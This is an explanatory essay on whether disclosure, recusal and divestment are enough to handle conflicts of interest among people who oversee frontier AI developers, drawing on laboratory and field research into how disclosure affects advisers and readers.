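# Are Disclosure and Recusal Enough for Conflicts of Interest in AI Safety Oversight?

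## What a conflict of interest is, and who oversees AI developers

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or a job, could bias a judgement that others trust someone to make. Doctors, auditors, judges and civil servants have long worked under rules about such conflicts, because the people who rely on them can seldom check their work. The same problem now arises in the oversight of AI developers, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. A fairly small group of people on boards, in testing organisations and on expert panels judges whether developers are managing the risks of their models. Many of these people have held shares in a developer, worked for one, or depended on one for money or access.

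The usual response is to ask them to disclose the link or to recuse themselves, which means stepping aside from the particular decision the link relates to. Whether these remedies are enough depends on how a conflict of interest causes harm.

### Primary and secondary interests

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished primary from secondary interests in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, and later guidance in medicine and government builds on this distinction. A primary interest is what a person's professional duty requires them to pursue, such as the patient's health for a doctor, a true result for a scientist, or a correct account of how dangerous an AI model is for someone reviewing it. Secondary interests are other things the person might want, such as income, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. There is usually nothing wrong with wanting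 these things, but they become a problem when they influence a decision that the primary interest should settle.

A conflict of interest in this sense is a risk that exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which adapts Thompson's scheme for American medicine, treats a finding of conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person. People told they have a conflict still often take offence and ask others to look at their record. But according to the National Academies, outsiders can rarely establish what motivated someone, and a serious attempt to find out would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision instead of the motive works no better, because most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and the experts who can may manage it only after the harm is done. The same problem arises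 with AI, where a mistaken finding that a model is safe may come to light only once the model is in use.

Rules tend to concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or loyalty, though the National Academies do not regard it as more corrupting. Fung and Thompson (2024), in *Conflict of interest in government*, apply the same scheme to public officials, whose primary interest is the public's and whose secondary interests often come from private life.

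### How bias arises without intent

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the typical conflicted doctor sincerely asks what is best for the patient, finds that the answer is unclear, and settles on the option that also happens to pay. They reject the everyday picture of an adviser who knows the right answer and gives a different one for money. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process that Cain and Banker describe "moral seduction", and use it to explain why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict has compromised them.

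Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea in three experiments, only one of which used real auditors. In that experiment, 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm read five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were told that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who was considering putting money into the company. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor, a statistically significant difference.

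Eight percentage points is a modest difference, but the experiment gave the auditors only a weak reason to be biased. They read a few words about whose side they were on, met no client and had no fee to lose. They were also on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the experiment offered no reward for accuracy, it could not show whether auditors with a strong desire to be accurate could have overcome the bias.

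The researchers tested that question in two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public. Groups of four acted out the sale of a fictional firm, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first reported to their own side. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the firm at $14 million, and agents whose valuations were within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. If the agents had slanted their reports only to please their clients, the two sides' private valuations should have been similar. Sellers' agents privately valued the firm at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the last experiment, where every agent received a flat fee, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

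In the second experiment, some agents earned a flat $9, some a share of their client's result, and some the chance of future business from the client. The form of payment had no significant effect on their private valuations. Even the flat-fee agents leaned toward their client's side, though they gained nothing by it. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to one side shaped the agents' beliefs more than money did. The agents were only partly aware of this influence. Buyers' agents guessed that their role had lowered their private valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors'.

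Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. Whether it reduced the bias is unknown, because every agent could earn the bonus and there was no group without it for comparison. Three dollars is also a weak incentive compared with a professional reputation or the threat of a lawsuit, and the researchers say the lack of any punishment is perhaps the most serious limit on their results. They also say some agents may have kept their private figure close to their public one to be consistent. The agents saw their client's valuation before writing their own, and the two were fairly strongly correlated (0.63), though the effect of taking a side remained after statistically controlling for this. An evaluator who starts from a developer's own account of its model's safety is in a somewhat similar position.

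Moore and colleagues end with the example of US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia. In 2004 he refused to step aside from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, an old friend who had recently flown him to a duck hunt. Scalia replied that the country was in deep trouble if people could reasonably think a justice "can be bought so cheap". His reply addresses bribery but not the worry that friendship makes a friend's case look stronger, an effect that an honest judge would have trouble noticing.

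### What each remedy changes

Suppose an evaluator, Hanna, owns $200,000 of shares in a developer. Her organisation asks her to lead its review of whether the developer's next model could help an attacker shut down a power grid. A damaging finding might delay the release and lower the share price by 10%, which would cost her $20,000.

Disclosure means that a person tells the body or the public about a tie and keeps taking part. If Hanna reports the shares, other people know about them, but she still writes the findings and still stands to lose the $20,000.

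If she recuses herself, a colleague leads this review in her place, and she keeps her post and her shares. Her incentive is unchanged, but she can no longer act on it by leading the review. It may still affect the report indirectly, if she discusses the case with the colleague or if the colleague wants to stay on good terms with her. The question of recusal also comes up again with the next review that could move the share price, perhaps including a review of a rival.

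Divestment means giving up the tie itself. If Hanna sells her shares, she no longer has $20,000 at stake and can lead the review. But if she once worked at the developer and still has friends there, selling the shares doesn't remove those ties.

A waiver is official permission for someone to take part despite a tie that would normally bar them. Hanna's employer might grant her one because nobody else on staff understands power grids. She keeps her shares and her role, and the employer accepts the risk.

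American federal law combines these tools. A criminal statute requires executive-branch employees to stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. The US Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* describes recusal as often the right remedy, unless the work is central to the employee's job or nobody else can readily take it on. In either case, the agency may direct the employee to sell the asset. Agencies generally consider a waiver only when neither recusal nor a sale is reasonable. Moving the shares into a blind trust, which an independent trustee manages, would not help Hanna at first, because the original holdings still count as a conflict until the trustee has sold them or their value has fallen below $1,000. Members of advisory committees get easier terms, because under the text in OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*, the official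 who appoints them can certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

These rules apply to people who work for the US government. Private evaluators and company boards write their own rules, and Hanna would follow whatever her employer had adopted.

### The bodies and their ties

Three kinds of body do most of the oversight of AI developers. One is the company safety board, which is a board, committee or trust within a developer's governance that oversees safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example, and it has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another.

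An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. One argument for using outside evaluators is that developers have an obvious conflict of interest when they assess their own models. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025) lists this conflict among the key difficulties in deciding who should develop the tests. METR, a non-profit that has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, undertakes to mitigate its own conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in 2026 that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators, meaning outside staff with the same access as the developer's employees.

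The remaining kind is the advisory panel, a group of experts that a government or international body appoints to assess AI risks or advise on them. One example is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

A tie is any link that creates a secondary interest. The main kinds are these:

- Equity. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work.
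- Fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the case that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. Where the developer is the one paying, the evaluator has a customer to keep.
- Grants, donations and access. METR lives on donations, and developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs a developer's continued permission to see its models and data has what one can call access dependence, even if no money changes hands.
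- Past employment. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, had worked at OpenAI until 2021.
- Prospective employment. US federal rules treat the finances of an employee's prospective employer as if they were the employee's own.
- Family and friendship. The Office of Government Ethics (1999) advised federal staff that a personal friendship can raise enough doubt about impartiality to justify recusal.

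The judgements these bodies make leave a good deal of room for unintended bias. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and described the figures as subjective beliefs with no precise or stable model behind them. Other informed people could defend quite different numbers. For anyone, estimating this risk is more like judging the auditors' unclear cases than doing a calculation with a right answer.

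### Four tests of "enough"

People who disagree about whether disclosure and recusal are enough often have different effects in mind. Four questions separate those effects so that evidence could settle each one.

1. Does the tied person's judgement become less biased? The test is to compare the same kind of judgement with the remedy and without it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, set out the theory on which disclosure should help: advisers who know that others will discount conflicted advice have a reason to avoid conflicts in the first place. They also describe a way for it to do harm, which they call moral licensing. An adviser who has admitted the conflict may feel freer to give biased advice, on the grounds that the listener has had fair warning.

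2. Do readers correct for the bias that remains? Disclosure leaves this work to them, and it is harder than it sounds, because a reader needs to know the size of the bias as well as its direction. Someone who learned only that a valuation came from a buyer's agent in the 2010 experiment could have guessed that it was too low. The right correction was about $4.2 million, and the agents themselves had no idea of that. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that readers who cannot tell how a conflict affects advice may simply ignore the disclosure.

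3. Does the body decide as it would have without the tie? Boards and panels reach their conclusions together, so one member's bias can be outvoted or can spread. A member may leave the room for the vote after months of shaping how colleagues see the issue. Recusal can also take away the person who understood the problem best, and a worse-informed decision is a change too. This is the hardest of the four to observe, since nobody sees the decision that the body would otherwise have made.

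4. Does the remedy reach all the ties that matter? A rule can deal perfectly with shares and miss everything else. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* points out that the federal recusal statute applies only to current interests and to jobs under negotiation. A former employee of a developer who had sold every share and had no pension from it would fall outside that statute, although other federal rules catch some past ties, such as an "extraordinary payment" from a former employer on the way into government. A rule can also reach too far. Harsha, in *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, relates an example that Fung and Thompson use: an economist of education could not work on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, still had student debt. AI oversight draws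 on a small pool of specialists, and a rule that caught ties of that sort would shut out people who are hard to replace.

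## Laboratory experiments on disclosure

Laboratory experiments can test two of these four questions: whether disclosure makes a conflicted person's judgement less biased, and whether readers correct for the bias that remains. An experimenter can give some advisers a reason to mislead, reveal that reason to randomly chosen readers, and compare the advisers' and readers' answers with the truth. In several such experiments, disclosure made the advice worse and left readers no better off. In others it helped, mostly because advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict avoided having one.

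### The coin-jar experiment

Most of the later work builds on an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the fullest account of it.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, 67 of them advisers and 80 estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers took turns examining a jar of coins closely and wrote a suggested value. They knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote an estimate. Estimators knew that the advisers had been given a range, but not what it was.

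Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing once the error passed $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted their estimators to be right. The others had a conflict of interest. They earned more the further the estimator overshot, from $1 for an estimate between 50 cents and $1 too high to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. For about half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the advice that described this arrangement, while for the other half the estimator was not told about it.

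After giving their advice, all the advisers recorded their own best guess at the jar's value, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. Comparing the two figures shows how far each adviser's advice departed from what they believed.

| Average over six jars | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
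| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers whose pay was not disclosed suggested values $3.32 above what they privately believed. With disclosure, the gap more than doubled, to $7.10. These figures exclude one adviser who suggested $4,000 for one jar and one cent for another. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice more, but not enough, so they made larger errors than estimators who did not see it. They also earned about a fifth less, though the difference in earnings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

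The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only by accident. People tend to underestimate coins in a jar, and even the advisers with no conflict privately valued them at only $15.62, so inflated advice was closer to the true value. Individual estimates still missed by more than those made without disclosure, apparently because they were more widely scattered. Cain accepts that this coincidence makes the result harder to interpret, since an estimator who sensibly marked down a conflicted adviser's figure could have been moving away from the right answer.

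Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore switched from coins to house prices. In the version in Cain's dissertation, 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of four homes near the Carnegie Mellon campus. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, and the advisers also saw its tax valuation and the recent prices of similar homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so an adviser could gain or lose the estimator's trust. Advisers who had to disclose wrote the disclosure out by hand.

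The houses had sold for about $190,400 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, while conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. The estimators advised by the conflicted group gave average estimates of $221,209 without disclosure and $229,605 with it, and disclosure cut their pay per house from $1.37 to $0.87. The rise in the average estimate could be chance (p = 0.23), but the fall in pay is statistically significant. Inflated advice could not help by accident this time, because the average estimate was too high in every group. In both experiments, participants learned some of the true values along the way. This did not noticeably protect the estimators, but they had only two or three rounds to use the information.

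### Why the advisers exaggerated more

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations, moral licensing and strategic exaggeration. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser who expects the reader to discount the advice exaggerates it to compensate, much as a seller who expects haggling raises the asking price.

Moral licensing could affect even a well-meaning oversight reviewer with no wish to steer anyone, because it requires only that the reviewer feel less bound by conscience. Strategic exaggeration, by contrast, requires an adviser who wants a particular outcome and is thinking about how the reader will react.

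*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the two explanations separately, with mixed results for strategic exaggeration. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group showed "strategic restraint", toning it down because they expected an informed reader to dismiss anything too obviously inflated. Loewenstein and colleagues also admit that strategic exaggeration makes limited sense as a calculation, since an adviser who gains from inflating the advice and has no scruples about it would already have inflated it as far as possible.

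In the test of moral licensing, participants judged it less unethical to give biased advice intended to mislead someone when a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for moral licensing. However, the test measured what people excuse, and people do not do everything they would excuse.

In psychology, moral licensing also refers more broadly to people behaving worse after doing something good. Researchers are still testing how reliable that general effect is. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, described a mass replication project by 22 doctoral students in a seminar that Don Moore, one of the coin-jar researchers, taught with Leif Nelson. The students started from 224 articles and chose experiments to repeat. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, treats the effect as partly due to reputation, which would make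 its size depend on whether anyone is watching. If the general effect turned out to be weak, moral licensing would be a more doubtful explanation for the coin-jar result, but the advisers' extra exaggeration would still need explaining.

### When a larger discount is large enough

Whether disclosure helps a reader depends on two changes that work against each other. Suppose that without disclosure an adviser exaggerates by *x* and the reader takes off *d0*. The reader's estimate is then too high by *x* − *d0*. With disclosure, the adviser exaggerates by a further *e* and the reader takes off *d1* instead, so the estimate is too high by *x* + *e* − *d1*. Disclosure reduces the error only if

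*d1* − *d0* > *e*.

In other words, the reader's extra discount has to be bigger than the adviser's extra exaggeration.

In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure raised the average advice from $20.16 to $24.16, so the extra exaggeration, *e*, was $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice by $3.35 without disclosure ($20.16 − $16.81) and by $6.02 with it ($24.16 − $18.14). The extra discount of $2.67 was $1.33 less than the extra exaggeration, so the average estimate rose by $1.33.

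In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed 97 advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them that 409 were filled in. Each adviser then advised a reader who could see only nine of the dots. Readers earned $5 for guessing within 10 of the right number. Advisers earned $5 if the reader guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosing this conflict of interest raised the advisers' average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

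| | Extra exaggeration (*e*) | Discount without disclosure (*d0*) | Discount with disclosure (*d1*) | Extra discount (*d1* − *d0*) | Rise in average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | $4.00 | $3.35 | $6.02 | $2.67 | $1.33 |
| Houses | $19,256 | $14,929 | $25,789 | $10,860 | $8,396 |
| Dots | 63 | 15 | −9 | −24 | 86 |

In the dots experiment, the discount is negative because readers who saw the disclosure guessed higher on average than the advice, even though they said they trusted it less. Their guesses varied widely, so a few extreme ones may have raised the average.

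Some of these differences between group averages are uncertain. In the coin-jar experiment, neither the larger discount (p = 0.11) nor the higher average estimate (p = 0.19) was statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that advisers exaggerated more and estimators made larger errors. The inequality also describes only the average reader. If half the readers ignore a disclosure and the other half reject the advice entirely, the average discount may be about right even though hardly anyone makes a good estimate.

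Readers discount too little partly because of anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is in view and adjust too little. Cain describes an experiment with Moore in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up, and some that the person was trying to push it down. Others read that the number was random, or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another, the kind of vague wording that companies often use. Answers shifted strongly toward the suggested numbers, and the choice of warning made no significant difference, even when it told students which way the bias ran.

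In another part of the 2011 research, people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the second opinion helped only under near-ideal conditions, in which the conflicted advice was clearly biased, both advisers' positions were disclosed, and the reader received both opinions at once. A panel that includes some members without ties could in principle meet those conditions, provided that those members form their own view instead of commenting on a draft by the member with the tie.

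Disclosure can even make readers more trusting. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and so find the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. An AI researcher who discloses five years at a leading developer is also listing a qualification.

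### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

People may see that advice is suspect and follow it anyway. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, gave people a choice in which the worse option was easy to recognise. They recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser, who picked one of two dice to roll for a prize. Choosers could see all the prizes. Die A had clearly better ones, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest got their own roll only if the chooser picked die B.

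When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, 76% of choosers picked die B, compared with 42% when advisers did not disclose it. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended die B, those who received the disclosure were less likely to believe that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first. They were also less pleased with their choice and said they would have felt more uncomfortable turning the recommendation down.

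The researchers call one source of this pressure the "panhandler effect". Once both people know that the adviser stands to gain, the disclosure works like a request for a favour, which is awkward to refuse face to face. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes another source, the worry that rejecting advice just after an adviser has admitted a conflict may look like an accusation that the conflict has corrupted the adviser. They found that this worry arose whether the conflict was large or small, and whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law.

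Choosers might have given in so easily because the stakes were small and they lost little by being kind. Sah and colleagues therefore repeated the dice experiment with 62 new pairs and a top prize of $50. Disclosure raised the share of choosers who picked the worse die from 30% to 75%. The stakes were still tiny compared with a decision about releasing an AI model, and a bad choice hurt only the chooser. A board member who gave way to a colleague out of politeness would put other people at risk, which might make it easier to refuse.

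In the dice experiments, disclosure did not clearly make the advice worse. Advisers recommended die B 77% of the time without disclosure and 88% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, and the higher-stakes version gave a similar result. There was a hint of moral licensing in the advisers' own choice of die. When the chooser had picked die B, the adviser could privately roll either die. Of the advisers who had disclosed, 62% took the better die, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that those who had not disclosed were trying to persuade themselves that their advice had been sound. In the higher-stakes version, however, this difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

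The pressure was easier to reduce than the exaggeration. In a third dice experiment, the experimenters sent some choosers a note about the conflict and asked them not to mention it to the adviser. Among choosers whose adviser recommended die B, 52% of those who got the note picked it, compared with 84% of those whose adviser disclosed the conflict in person. The two groups trusted their advisers about equally. Letting choosers decide in private, or change their minds later, also reduced the pressure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) therefore recommends that a third party disclose the conflict and that readers be encouraged to think it over.

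On many committees, a member declares a tie at the start of a meeting and then argues for a position in front of colleagues who must agree or disagree on the spot. If the dice results apply here too, committees would do better to have a secretary circulate the declarations beforehand and have members record their views privately before anyone speaks.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein suspected that this was why disclosure did so badly, and in their second experiment they let advisers choose how they would be paid. An adviser could choose to receive $5 if the reader's estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

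Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose to have the conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they knew the reader would learn of their choice. The average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of readers who came within 10 dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason, and refusing cost them money on average.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a voluntary disclosure group. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict was 39% with no disclosure, 16% with mandatory disclosure and about 23% with voluntary disclosure. About half of readers got the right answer under either kind of disclosure, compared with 30% without it. Every adviser in the voluntary group who refused the conflict told the reader so. Readers in that group also knew when an adviser had declined to disclose,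 so they could infer something from silence, which readers elsewhere often can't do.

These experiments are the best laboratory evidence in favour of disclosure, and the benefit came from advisers giving up the conflict. Advisers who kept it were no more honest when they had to disclose it. In the third experiment, their advice was 146 dots too high with mandatory disclosure and 144 too high with none, although the first figure comes from only 14 advisers. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to help most with ties that a person can still decline or end, such as a consulting fee or a block of shares. A former employee of a developer cannot undo having worked there, so disclosure works more as it did in the coin-jar experiment.

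### Professional norms and reputation

Disclosure may affect professionals differently from students in a laboratory, who have no professional code to live up to. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure draws an adviser's attention to whatever conduct seems normal in the setting. On this account, it makes advice more biased where people expect advisers to look after themselves and less biased where they expect the client to come first. Ordinary participants tended to give more biased advice after disclosure when they played financial advisers, and less biased advice when they played medical ones. Disclosure typically reduced bias among real professionals in both fields.

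That last finding is a serious reason to doubt that the coin-jar result applies directly to expert reviewers. It also raises the question of which norms AI evaluators have. Medicine has had a long time to teach doctors that the patient comes first. AI evaluation is a young field, and many of its practitioners have moved between developers, evaluators and government, so they may be less sure whose interests come first.

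Reputation might restrain advisers even where norms are weak. Deck and Tracy (2020) tested this in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* with 72 participants in groups of two advisers and two readers. The advisers looked at pictures of two jars of coins, A and B, and estimated the value of each. Each reader saw the advisers' star ratings from earlier readers, chose one adviser, saw that adviser's estimates and picked a jar. The reader then received the value of that jar and a rough indication of the other's, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. An adviser earned 75 cents for each reader who chose them, and another 50 cents if that reader picked jar A.

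Advisers had good reason to protect their ratings, because being rated one star above the rival raised their chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points. The researchers measured bias by comparing an adviser's estimates of the same jar when it was jar A, which carried the bonus, and when it was jar B. Without disclosure, they found no sign of bias. Estimates were 11 cents lower when the jar was jar A, a difference well within chance. When readers knew about the bonus, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents more if it was jar A. Those readers also picked jar A more often than the estimates alone would explain, which is consistent with wanting to do the adviser a favour.

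The effect is small, about 3% of the value of a typical jar. It is also less certain than the p = 0.01 from the main comparison implies, because a stricter analysis that accounts for each adviser's repeated estimates gives p = 0.099. Deck and Tracy point out that advisers earned most of their money from being chosen and little from the conflict, and that a larger conflict might outweigh their concern for their reputation. In the experiment, the people who chose the advisers also needed accurate advice. But when a developer decides which evaluator may see its models, the evaluator has a reputation to protect with both the developer and the public, who may want different things.

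Work outside the original team also supports the finding that disclosure can make advice worse. Besides Deck and Tracy, Robertson replicated and extended the coin-jar experiment in *Biased Advice* and argued that mandatory disclosure can hurt lay readers by worsening the advice they get.

### What coin jars can show about experts

Cain and Banker defend the pessimistic experiments by arguing that the favourable ones are unrealistic. They say disclosure works in the laboratory when an adviser is obviously lying, but real experts are seldom in that position. For example, a doctor with a drug-company contract who prescribes the company's drug can usually point to a medical reason for it.

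Cain and Banker apply this argument to three pieces of research. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when readers received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. But their advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, many gave figures outside that range, and the feedback often exposed them. In another experiment, disclosure helped when readers could punish bad advisers, but the computer always imposed the penalty when a reader asked for it. In some versions of Sah's research on norms, Cain and Banker say, the medical advisers knew they were recommending the worse option, while the financial advisers had room for doubt. In versions where neither group had room for doubt, they argue, the results suggested only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying when medical norms apply.

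The argument has force, but it also applies to the coin-jar experiment. The advisers' private estimates averaged $16.95 with disclosure and $16.79 without it, so they did not believe the jars were worth $24, and almost all of the extra exaggeration was deliberate. Cain and Banker are mainly worried about bias that professionals do not notice. The experiments on auditors and company valuations found signs of such bias but did not test disclosure. So none of these experiments directly shows how disclosure affects an honest expert who has talked herself into a convenient conclusion.

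Cain and Banker's criticism mostly doesn't apply to Sah and Loewenstein's results on avoiding conflicts, because the benefit of disclosure came before anyone gave advice. But the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments knew the exact number of dots, so they could see that they would have to mislead someone to earn the conflicted pay. An expert who is confident of her own objectivity may not expect her shares to make her mislead anyone, so she may keep them.

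Whether disclosure restrains advisers may depend less on how obvious a lie is to them than on the risk of exposure. In the first version of the dots experiment, advisers knew the right answer, so any exaggeration was a plain lie, but their readers had no way of catching it. Disclosure tripled the exaggeration. In the experiments with feedback and with penalties, where disclosure reduced bias, readers could often find out who had lied or have the liar punished.

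Expert readers might also do better than students. Cain expects disclosure to help people who know from experience how much to discount, such as institutional investors, experienced lawyers and managers in government agencies. Members of AI safety boards are closer to that group than to first-time house buyers, because they know the field and meet the same advisers repeatedly. But they often lack experience of finding out who was right. If an evaluator reports that a model failed to break into a test network, another team with access can rerun the test, which may reveal a slanted report. If the evaluator puts the chance of losing control of the model at 4%, a board member who knows about the evaluator's shares has no record of past estimates and outcomes to help judge whether the honest figure would have been 5% or 15%.

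## Disclosure in medicine, scientific journals and finance

Most of the people who handled disclosures badly in laboratory studies were students or members of the public. Cain expected experienced professionals to do better, because they have learned roughly how much to discount advice from people with conflicts. Some conflicts of interest in medicine, scientific publishing and stock-market research have been public for decades, so researchers can check how working professionals respond to them. Peer reviewers at one medical journal made no use of authors' disclosures, but large investors adjusted for analysts' conflicts with some skill, and some doctors changed their prescribing once the public could find out who paid them.

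### Peer reviewers who saw authors' conflicts

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its field. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers between 2014 and 2018. The journal normally doesn't show reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. During the trial, software emailed the declarations to about half the reviewers, and the rest received only the manuscript. The main analysis compared the two groups' scores for the same manuscripts.

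Reviewers rated how desirable each manuscript was for publication, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.74 from reviewers who were given the declarations and 2.70 from those who were not. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Discounting these papers would have lowered the ratings from reviewers given the declarations, but their ratings were slightly higher, by a margin small enough to be chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26). The journal's editors had said in earlier research that it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper, which the trial was easily large enough to detect.

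In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who were emailed the declarations remembered seeing them, so most had not simply overlooked the email. Reviewers generally believed they could correct for a conflict they knew about. The researchers then showed the declarations to reviewers who had not seen them and asked what score they would have given. These reviewers' answers hardly differed from their original scores.

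This result is evidence against disclosure only if the papers with conflicts deserved lower scores, which the trial could not establish. Many of the conflicts may also have been harmless. Only 22% of the manuscripts with a declared conflict reported commercial funding, and slightly more reported government grants. On average, reviewers of these manuscripts disagreed that the authors had significant conflicts (2.11 on a scale from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree"). Papers with commercial funding scored almost the same with and without disclosure, but there were too few of them to rule out that disclosure lowered their scores by about a quarter of a point.

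John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers what to do about a conflict. The reviewers could have recommended rejection, checked the methods more closely or asked for another expert, and the profession has no agreed answer. Members of an AI company's safety board face the same problem if the board circulates a list of their shareholdings without a rule for how to act on it.

### Discounting good and bad studies alike

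Doctors do sometimes judge a trial differently when an experiment shows them who funded it. In one experiment, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and reported by Medical Xpress (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave a national sample of American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three fictional drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigour (high, medium or low) and which of three disclosures its summary carried. Industry funding lowered the doctors' opinion of a trial about as much when the trial was rigorous as when it was weak.

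Discounting every industry-funded result by the same amount is a poor correction. Suppose two industry-funded trials of different drugs each report that the drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. The first trial is rigorous and its figure is right, but the second is careless and the true figure is 4. A doctor who believes both reports overestimates the second drug by 6. If she takes 3 off each figure, she is wrong by 3 about both drugs, so her total error is the same and she now underrates the first drug. A better discount would depend on how much room each study left for bias.

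The doctors had some reason to be cautious about rigorous trials. John and colleagues cite evidence that industry-funded trials favour the sponsor even after researchers adjust for study quality. A company can also withhold an unfavourable trial, and readers could not tell this from the summary of a favourable one. But if readers discount all work by researchers with ties equally, being careful does not protect those researchers from suspicion. Suppose that Hanna, the evaluator with $200,000 of shares, published a log of every attack her team attempted on a simulated power grid. Readers could check much of her work, and they would have less reason to discount it than if she had published only a verdict.

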